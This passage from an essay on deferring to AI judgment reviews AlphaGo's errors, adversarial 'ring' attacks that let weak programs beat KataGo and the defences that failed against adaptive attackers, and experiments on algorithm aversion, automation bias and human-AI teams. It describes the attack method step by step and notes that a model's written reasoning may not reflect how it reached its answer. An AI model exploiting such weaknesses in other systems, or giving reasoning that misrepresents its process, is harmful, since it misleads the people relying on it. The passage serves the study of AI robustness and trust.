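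Understanding matters more when people want to learn something beyond the verdict. Jäger points out that a good teacher wants pupils to see where their reasoning goes wrong, and would be disappointed if they simply dropped it. An engineer who sees a win rate of 60% after a group dies cannot learn from that number what was wrong with thinking the group mattered.

### Lange's rule in games four and five

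*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) offers a rule designed for machines, under which users weigh a machine's verdict with their own reasons. Lange accepts Hauswald's broad view of authority but rejects letting the verdict replace those reasons, partly because users may assume that a successful machine has already considered them. Machines also show few signs of hesitation, and a user who drops their own reasons for an unexplained output has no reasons left. Lange adds that weighing helps experts keep their skills.

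Under Lange's rule, users defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds. The table applies these conditions to AlphaGo's delusion in game four and the death of its group in game five.

| Condition for withholding deference | Game four, from move 79 until the estimate fell | Game five, just after move 58 |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the machine's tested field | No | No |
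| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | Yes, the team knew about delusions | Yes, and a group had just died |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | Unclear: professionals admired Lee's wedge | Arguable: professionals saw a blunder, but AlphaGo had the stronger record |
| The user has reasons the machine probably did not consider | None that the team knew of | Apparently: a standard tactic |

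The condition about recurring errors is too broad. The team knew about delusions before the match began, so the condition held in every game, including those in which AlphaGo judged the position well. If that were enough reason not to defer, the engineers should never have deferred. A more useful condition is that the errors recur in positions like the present one. In game five they plausibly did, since delusions tended to concern whether groups were alive. In game four the team had no comparable warning until the estimate fell.

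Under this narrower reading, the rule would have the engineers defer in game four while AlphaGo is wrong, and withhold deference in game five while it is probably right. Two games are not enough to refute the rule. Withholding deference also means only not taking the machine's word, so Lange's rule would have justified uncertainty at move 58 but not the firm disbelief that Silver remembers.

The last condition needs further revision. BuzzFeed News reported that Hassabis attributed AlphaGo's trouble in game five to a tesuji, a clever tactical move, by Lee. If AlphaGo had not learned the tactic, the engineers had a reason that its evaluation had not taken into account, which satisfies the condition. But this was mainly a reason to doubt AlphaGo's moves in the fight and its win rates before the tactic worked. By move 60 the tactic was over, and the new win rate came from a search that started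 with the resulting position, so AlphaGo could account for the tactic's effects without having to predict it.

A better version would therefore have users withhold deference only while the machine lacks the evidence. If they can give it the evidence, they should, and then look at its updated verdict. This applies Elga's suggestion, and Lange allows for it, noting that a user can ask an AI system for an updated assessment. In Go, the program updates its verdict automatically because it searches the new position at every turn.

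After the update, AlphaGo's win rate had hardly changed. Either the estimate already accounted for the loss of the group, or AlphaGo was still treating the dead stones as alive. The engineers could have tested this by giving another copy of the program a position in which Lee had spent extra moves capturing the stones. Capturing stones that are already dead gains very little, so a sharp fall in the win rate would have suggested that AlphaGo had been treating them as alive.

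Even the repaired condition would not have helped in game four, where AlphaGo misjudged a wedge that was already on the board. Hall distinguishes experts who have more information from experts who are better at assessing it. AlphaGo could only be the second kind, because both players in Go see the whole position. People can't detect an error of assessment with a condition about missing evidence, and they can detect one with the condition about recurring errors only if they know which kinds of position the program misjudges. DeepMind's knowledge of delusions was too general to identify those kinds of position.

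## Tests that look for errors in Go programs stronger than any human

After Seoul, DeepMind trained new versions of AlphaGo that were supposed to correct its delusions without anyone having to find them. Since 2022 other researchers have searched for errors in AlphaGo's successors and found positions that a beginner can judge better than programs that beat every professional.

### More self-play as a repair

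In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, David Silver traced AlphaGo's delusions to the human games it had learned from, its search and its learning algorithm. He argued that the only way to remove errors from a complex system is to let the system correct them. If a program playing against itself estimates that it is winning and then loses, the estimate was probably too high, and training lowers it. With enough games, every delusion should lead to a loss and then disappear.

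A match between AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, and the version that had played in Seoul tested this argument. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. A program with a 3% chance of losing each game would win all 100 only about 5% of the time, so AlphaGo Zero's chance of losing was probably below 3%. But a delusion leads to a loss only if the opponent takes advantage of it, and the Seoul version was playing its usual moves, not searching for weak spots.

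Reviews of game four have the same limitation. AI Sensei's review suggests that KataGo handles the position that misled AlphaGo, but that is only one position, and the most famous in computer Go.

Fridman asked whether correcting one error might create another. Silver agreed that it does, but offered a mathematical reassurance. If a program could store a separate value for every position in a table, self-improvement would eventually lead to perfect play, whatever new errors appeared on the way. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so no computer can hold that table. A network has to estimate the value of most positions from their similarity to positions it has trained on, and self-play supplies only those that two copies of the same program reach.

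Silver also made a testable forecast that rerunning the algorithm with much more computing power would produce a system that beat the previous one 100–0, and that this could continue for the rest of his lifetime. Even if he is right, a program can keep getting stronger while the same gap in its knowledge remains. KataGo's developer supplements ordinary self-play by starting 14% of training games from specially chosen positions that seldom come up otherwise, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

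### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to inspect its weights. The attacking program began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns in these games, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies.

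The attacking program would have learned little from losing every game, so its training began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won more than half its games, the team moved it on to a stronger version. Once it could beat the newest version, they kept doubling the amount of search KataGo used.

The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon and trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious weakness.

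The new attacker starts by building a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the team analysed, the enclosure took more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move at any time before move 189, and the team thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move.

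The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo at different amounts of search, measured in simulations per move. At about 128 simulations, KataGo is already stronger than any human.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points, but more search clearly helps. It is not a practical fix, because 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

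The attacker itself plays at a novice's level. It earned a rank of about 17 kyu in over 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, and a team member who was new to Go also beat it. A single rating scale cannot represent these results, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker.

An early, much weaker version of KataGo did better against some stages of the attacker. The team's analysis suggests that this version did not detect the trap either. But when it was far ahead, it often played defensive moves that seemed unnecessary, and some of them happened to save the group.

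People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, then the strongest program available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. The attack worked for him against both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move, and other people have used it against several more programs. The weakness is therefore common to programs of this kind. The automated attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6% of its games against Leela Zero.

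### KataGo's confidence before it lost

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring. AlphaGo's estimate in game four was lower, at 70%. Anyone who trusted KataGo more when its estimate was high would have trusted it most in games it was about to lose.

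The attacker's estimates were less confident than KataGo's and changed more slowly. The difference is clearest in the games decided by passing. After its last move in those games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. The attacker estimated its chance at 98.6% and won 98.8%. The attacker loses to novices, yet it judged these positions far better than KataGo did. A program that is an authority on Go in general can therefore be a poor guide to one part of the game.

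### How far each defence held

David Wu, KataGo's creator, responded in December 2022 by having KataGo start 0.08% of its training games from selected positions containing such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained network, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the new network, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move.

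Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suspected that this network had learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that the rule failed for large rings. The team therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

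They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows the results with the defended program running 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ring positions, December 2023 network | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked ring positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 9% |
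| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because some attackers had more training than others. The transformer program in the last row had far less training than KataGo and was only about as strong as the best humans, and its attacker used more than four times as much computing power as it did. The result therefore shows that changing the network did not remove the weakness, but not that transformers can be defeated with little computing power. The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 simulations without any training against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays opponents that judge groups as it does may never have to learn that its way of judging them is wrong.

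One of their results counts directly against Silver's argument. With more self-play training, the transformer program became stronger but also more vulnerable to the original attacker. The same happened to a convolutional program they trained for comparison.

All the successful attacks at high levels of search used rings. They differed in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, which was enough to defeat a program that had trained on earlier rings. Human players see them all as the same trick, and someone who can defend against one can defend against the rest. The December 2023 network also had a different weakness. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from capturing a stone in return. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations, but it was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

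Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for judging such programs, called human-robustness. A program fails if an observer who knows everything could consistently get a substantially better result by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill, without telling them what will happen next. None of the defended programs passed, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the game virtually every time. This also shows that a strong program need not be efficient in Arbital's sense, since an amateur who has learned about rings can predict some of its mistakes.

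With the defences in place, new attacks took more computing power to find than the original one had, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the non-profit institute that led the work. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. People also found the attack harder to carry out. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network in March 2024 when it played without search, but beating it with more search demands a precision that is difficult for humans to learn, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. The defence also weakened the nine-round program in ordinary play, where the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

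*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reduced the problem further with a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, cutting the ring attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. The network still loses about one game in four to an opponent that amateurs can beat, and the paper leaves designing other attacks on it to future research. When Tseng and colleagues published the final version of their study in April 2025, they again reported that none of their defences withstood an attacker that adapts to it. Developers can protect a Go program against a known attack with little effort, but no one has yet shown that a program this strong can withstand new ones.

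### Two extra stones for Shin Jin-seo

KataGo made a very different impression in an ordinary match. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, meaning that he, as the weaker player, had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Shin lost the first game heavily but won the second by 4½ points, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, a South Korean news report.

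Shin won the deciding game by 11½ points. He had started it 18½ points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報. If that 99% is a sound estimate for two players of KataGo's strength, a player as good as KataGo would have had about a 3% chance of losing at least one of the three games (1 − 0.99³). Shin lost one, which is good evidence that he is weaker than KataGo.

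The margins support the same conclusion. Shin finished both of his wins with a smaller lead than he had at the start, so KataGo gained on him even when it lost. This evidence is weaker, because a player who is ahead may give up points to make the win safe.

The match does not measure the gap exactly, because it lasted only three games and the time limits favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, gives these conditions.

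Shin won without relying on a hidden weakness. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that filled much of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. The deciding game had no fierce fighting in the middle. 羊城晚报 explains that strong players avoid fights with such programs because a program that starts a fight, or leaves a weak group undefended, almost certainly has a good continuation ready.

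An opponent defers to a program by assuming that its apparent mistakes must be sound, as Kasparov did with Deep Blue's exposed king. This is usually sensible against KataGo. Pelrine won by making an exception for groups that form a ring, which KataGo may leave undefended because it has misjudged the danger.

The best human player needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo, while an amateur could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win. They played different versions several years apart, so adding the two handicaps doesn't measure the gap exactly. But the results show how little we can infer about a program's worst mistakes from its usual strength.

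### What a track record covers

A program's record depends on which positions its opponents have led it into. Let q be the share of games in which a weak spot comes up, f the program's chance of losing those games, and s its chance of losing any other game. Its overall chance of losing is

L = q × f + (1 − q) × s

Suppose a weak spot arises in one ordinary game in 100,000, and the program loses 97% of those games and 0.1% of the others. Its overall chance of losing is about 0.1%, and the weak spot adds almost nothing to it. But against an opponent who can bring about the weak spot in every game, the same program loses 97% of the time.

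Ordinary games are also a poor way to discover such a weakness. With these numbers, a tester who played 10,000 games would have a 90% chance of never meeting it, and would need about 300,000 games for a 95% chance of meeting it. Many professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo after its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

How much someone can rely on a good record therefore depends on how they use the program. KataGo's past accuracy in similar games is a fair guide for someone reviewing their own games, because no opponent is trying to mislead it. Someone who bets on KataGo against strangers cannot rely on that record in the same way, because one of them may have learned the ring attack.

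A deliberate search for errors is better evidence than a long record, but a failed search can also mislead. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred days of computing time on one processor, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. If the team had stopped a little earlier, KataGo would have looked much safer than it was.

When a search for errors succeeds, users can recognise positions that the program misjudges, which DeepMind's engineers could not do in Seoul. A Go player who knows about KataGo's weakness with rings of stones can spot one on the board and has a specific reason to doubt a 99% win rate. Even a novice may be right to overrule KataGo in such a position. This helps only with weaknesses that someone has already found.

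### Signs of error inside the program

One possible sign of an unknown error is that a program changes its verdict when it searches longer. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 simulations, and ran the search again. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But they also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while running a million simulations per move. Given a billion simulations, it still chose a losing move in all five, so a verdict can be wrong even if it doesn't change with more search.

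Attackers can also adapt to this check. When the attacker had trained against deeper search, KataGo made its fatal mistake an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against a weaker search. KataGo therefore has to look further ahead to see the mistake.

Another possible sign of error is disagreement between the policy network and the value network. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested AlphaZero for this on games small enough that the correct result of every position is known. AlphaZero played these games perfectly with search, but many of its value estimates were badly wrong. In some positions the policy network picked the winning move while the value network predicted a loss.

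*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives a way to measure the disagreement. It compares p(a), the probability that the policy network gives to each move a, with v(a), a second set of move probabilities that draws on the value network:

D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / v(a))

The sum runs over all the moves. If the two sets are identical, D is zero. If there are two moves, and the policy network gives them 90% and 10% while the second set gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 1.76.

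Used as an alarm, this measure would often go off while AlphaZero was playing perfectly, because search was making up for the bad value estimates. It could also miss a real error, because the two networks in both AlphaZero and KataGo are actually two outputs of one larger network and may share a mistake.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside KataGo's network for traces of the ring error. They made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with a complete ring in one and a broken ring in the other. At the 26th layer of the network, two or three groups of values differed sharply between the two positions. This difference did not appear in pairs where the ring was already broken in both positions. A developer might be able to use it to build an alarm, but the team examined only a few pairs, and the alarm would detect rings rather than errors in general.

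In two of these pairs, changing the stones affected neither the best move nor who was winning, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. A person can tell that at least one evaluation is wrong without knowing which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used the same idea on a chess program stronger than any human and found equivalent boards that it evaluated in opposite ways. In Go, it is hard to know which pairs to compare. Wang and colleagues could construct theirs because they already knew that rings were the problem.

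## Experiments on how people use advice from machines

Most people who rely on a machine cannot inspect its network or train an opponent to find its weak spots. They decide whether to follow its advice after seeing only the advice and perhaps some of the machine's past results. Psychologists have studied this decision in experiments since the 1990s and have found that people sometimes trust machines too little and sometimes too much. Which they do depends a good deal on what they know about the machine, what they compare it with, and how much effort it takes to check the advice.

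### Abandoning a forecast after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave that name to the tendency to choose a human forecast over a more accurate one from an algorithm. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They used application data from real former students to predict each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same data.

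Before the paid round, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. Another group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

The model was more accurate than people in every study, yet people who had seen its results chose it less often than people who had not. The table compares people who saw both sets of results with people who had not seen the model's.

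| Task and choice | People compared | Extra error in the human forecasts | Strength of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' success: the model or oneself | 271 | 15% | 0.38 |
| Students' success: the model or another participant | 264 | 15% | 0.23 |
| US states' air traffic: the model or oneself | 309 | 97% | 0.12 |
| The air traffic study repeated with more people | 783 | 90% | 0.15 |

The last column gives the phi coefficient, √(χ²/N), calculated from the published test statistics. It would be 0 if seeing the model's results made no difference to the choice and 1 if it completely determined the choice. Most participants who saw both the model's and the human's results had seen the model beat the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues analyzed only those participants, the effect was still clear in three of the four experiments.

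Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the larger air traffic study, the control group expected the model to give the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it got only 6 right. People who had seen its results lowered their guess to about 16, which was still too high. Their mistake was in how they weighed the model against themselves. Those who saw both sets of results estimated that the model was off by 6.5 places on average and that their own forecasts were off by 8.3, but they were less willing to bet on the model than people who had never seen its errors. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasts chose the human one.

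This is the closest laboratory parallel to the AlphaGo team's reaction after game four, when they had seen a program with better judgment than theirs fail, and then disbelieved it in the next game. But the participants began with inflated expectations, so the model's errors surprised them, whereas DeepMind's engineers already expected occasional delusions. The engineers also had a specific reason to doubt AlphaGo in game five, because one of its groups had died. The participants had no sign that the model's next forecasts would be worse than its earlier ones.

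AlphaGo's advantage over its makers was also much larger than the model's advantage over the participants, whose errors were at most about twice the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues don't know whether the effect would persist if the algorithm were many times more accurate. The table shows a weaker effect in the air traffic task, where the model's lead was larger, but the two tasks differ in other ways.

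### A small power to adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) looked for a way to make people more willing to use algorithms. They told 288 people that a model predicted students' test scores with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. When people had to accept all its forecasts unchanged or use none, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

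The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In an experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model if they could not change its forecasts. The figure rose to 71% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and to 68% if they could move it by only up to 2. Those in the last group moved the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average, far less than the model's usual error. People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts overall, because more of them used it.

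Giving people more freedom to change the model's forecasts could remove this benefit. In the air traffic task, some of the 1,040 participants could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. They chose the model as readily as people who could make only small changes, but their forecasts were no better than those of people who could not change the model's forecasts at all.

A later experiment with 818 people tested whether the remedy lasts once people have seen the model's errors. Those who had been able to adjust its forecasts were more tolerant of its mistakes and more likely to choose it again. However, being able to make token adjustments doesn't help people tell a good forecast from a bad one, and it would presumably also make them more willing to use a model they should abandon.

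### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average.

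The experimenters measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way towards advice labelled as an algorithm's and 30% of the way towards the same advice labelled as people's, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds and was advised 163 would move 45% of the way by changing to 174. Experiments in which people predicted how songs would rank in the charts (215 people) and how attractive one stranger would find another (286 people) gave similar results. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to forecast the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

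Whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes explains much of the conflict with Dietvorst's findings. Logg's participants had not, and Dietvorst's were also willing to use the model before they saw its results. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which it does not claim to show.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the air traffic task with 403 people who had seen no results. Among those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgement.

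These repetitions support both findings but leave the size of the effects uncertain. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated their air traffic study with more people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and the effect held. In Logg's version, most people initially preferred the algorithm to themselves, whereas Dietvorst's participants were roughly indifferent. In the 2020 paper, only 47% chose the air traffic model when they could not alter it. They knew its average error, which may have put them off, but they were also committing to 20 forecasts instead of one.

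The effect of the type of task is less settled. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites research in which people were more averse to algorithms on subjective or emotional questions, but Logg's participants preferred an algorithm's advice even about romantic attraction.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still trust the algorithm too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, the human advice was one person's guess and the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's guesses. Participants should have moved their own guesses about halfway towards the single person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they gave the algorithm more weight but underweighted it by more.

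Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals heavily discounted advice from every source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

### Following an aid against reliable instruments

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, found over-trust well before this debate began. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and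 map were always right.

The aid gave no prompt during 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41%, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3%. During 6 other events, the aid's instruction contradicted the instrument readings, and students followed it 65% of the time. This fully counts as over-trust because a glance at the gauges would have given them a decisive reason not to follow it.

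Yet the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They seem to have stopped checking without believing that checking was unnecessary. Students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its false instructions, and those who estimated a higher error rate followed fewer. These correlations are suggestive at best, because the analysis included only 39 students.

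Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Its help with ordinary events outweighed the mistakes it caused, but would not have if the aid had failed much more often.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students. Neither adding a second crew member nor prompting students to verify each instruction made a detectable difference. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the 6 false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many events when the aid gave no alert.

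Experienced pilots also relied too heavily on an automated warning in a related simulator study. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have checked other indicators. They said afterwards that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### How to tell warranted reliance from unwarranted

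The pilots' statements differed from their actions, which is why researchers separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the advice's accuracy. A study that reports only how often people follow a machine's advice therefore cannot show whether they should have followed it.

The usual solution is to count two things separately. Let x be the share of the machine's correct advice that people follow, y the share of its wrong advice that they override, and a the machine's accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, the final accuracy is

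a × x + (1 − a) × y

Someone who always follows the advice has x = 1 and y = 0, and is as accurate as the machine. Overriding raises accuracy only if

y / (1 − x) > a / (1 − a)

To do better than someone who always follows a machine's advice, a person who sometimes rejects it must reject wrong advice at a much higher rate than right advice. If the machine is right 75% of the time, the ratio of those two rates must be above 3, so a person who rejects 10% of its correct answers must reject more than 30% of its wrong ones. At 99% accuracy, the ratio must be above 99.

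*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, gave people advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The experiment varied how detailed the advice was, whether it came with an explanation in words, and whether the parts of the advice based on different kinds of data agreed. These changes affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. When people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

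The two counts still classify reliance by its outcome, so a person who follows wrong advice that nobody had reason to doubt lowers y without having over-trusted the machine. Skitka's experiment avoids this problem because the instruments always provided a reason to doubt a false instruction. Logg's method of asking for a first guess shows whether the advice changed someone's mind or merely matched what they already thought.

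### Explanations that make right and wrong advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people override a machine when it is wrong. Explanations ought to help, since a mistaken answer should come with a weak argument. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. The experimenters chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, which left room for each to correct the other.

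Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw its main explanation were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

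This average combines two effects that largely cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily see the AI's mistakes there and so learned to rely on it less.

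The logic questions show how an explanation can mislead. One of the experimenters wrote a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length. If someone can write a plausible argument for any answer, having one is weak evidence that an answer is right. The experimenters also tried showing an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

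### When people and machines do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

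When people alone did better than the AI, combining the two beat either one alone (g = 0.46). When the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of these combined systems.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. The last column gives the accuracy of a person who always knew whether to trust the AI or themselves, assuming the person's errors were independent of the AI's.

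| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

People achieved most of the possible gain on the bird task and none of it on the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own answer. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the tasks differ in more than people's skill. Across the experiments, displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

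The choice of baseline makes combinations look slightly worse than they are, because the better of two measured scores is sometimes higher only by chance. This is unlikely to explain a loss like the one with hotel reviews, where the AI was 18 percentage points ahead. The effects also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages poorly predict the effect for any particular system.

DeepMind's engineers, like the people judging hotel reviews, were far weaker than the machine at the task. These results suggest that AlphaGo would have played worse if the engineers had been free to replace its moves with their own.

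### Current language models

The same pattern appears in experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few of the experiments also tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

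Explanations appear more helpful in this newer set, where people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Bansal and colleagues. If an AI is right more often than its user, anything that makes the user follow it more will raise the user's score, even if the user gets no better at noticing its errors. The comparison is also between different experiments, so some other feature of the experiments with explanations may have caused the improvement.

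Advice from an AI can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. In one study reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with about 840 participants, wrong advice reduced how often people suspended judgement by 30 percentage points, even though doing so would often have been the best response. It also lowered the share of correct answers by 17 points. That drop shrank to 11 points when accuracy carried stakes, but people were no more willing to say they did not know.

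Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. To users, these steps appear to show how the model reached its conclusion. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that the steps encourage deference because they resemble careful human reasoning, which makes the model seem like the sort of thinker whose judgement one could adopt. This is a poor reason to defer, they argue, because the steps may not reflect the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary of them.

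This is an argument rather than an experiment, and Lack and colleagues say that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. They mention that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. That is weak evidence of over-trust, since many of the others may have had no reason to check. Their recommendation to discourage people from asking models for reasons also seems too strong. A user who can follow the model's stated steps may find a mistake in them, even if the model reached its answer another way.

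A direct test must vary the quality of the reasoning separately from how confident it sounds. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does this with chains of thought that contain missing steps, contradictions or invented claims, each presented in different tones. If people's trust is warranted, it should fall when the steps are flawed, whatever the tone. Citations raise a similar problem. According to the review of earlier experiments in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the sources barely support the claim.

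### Machines near human level, questions with known answers

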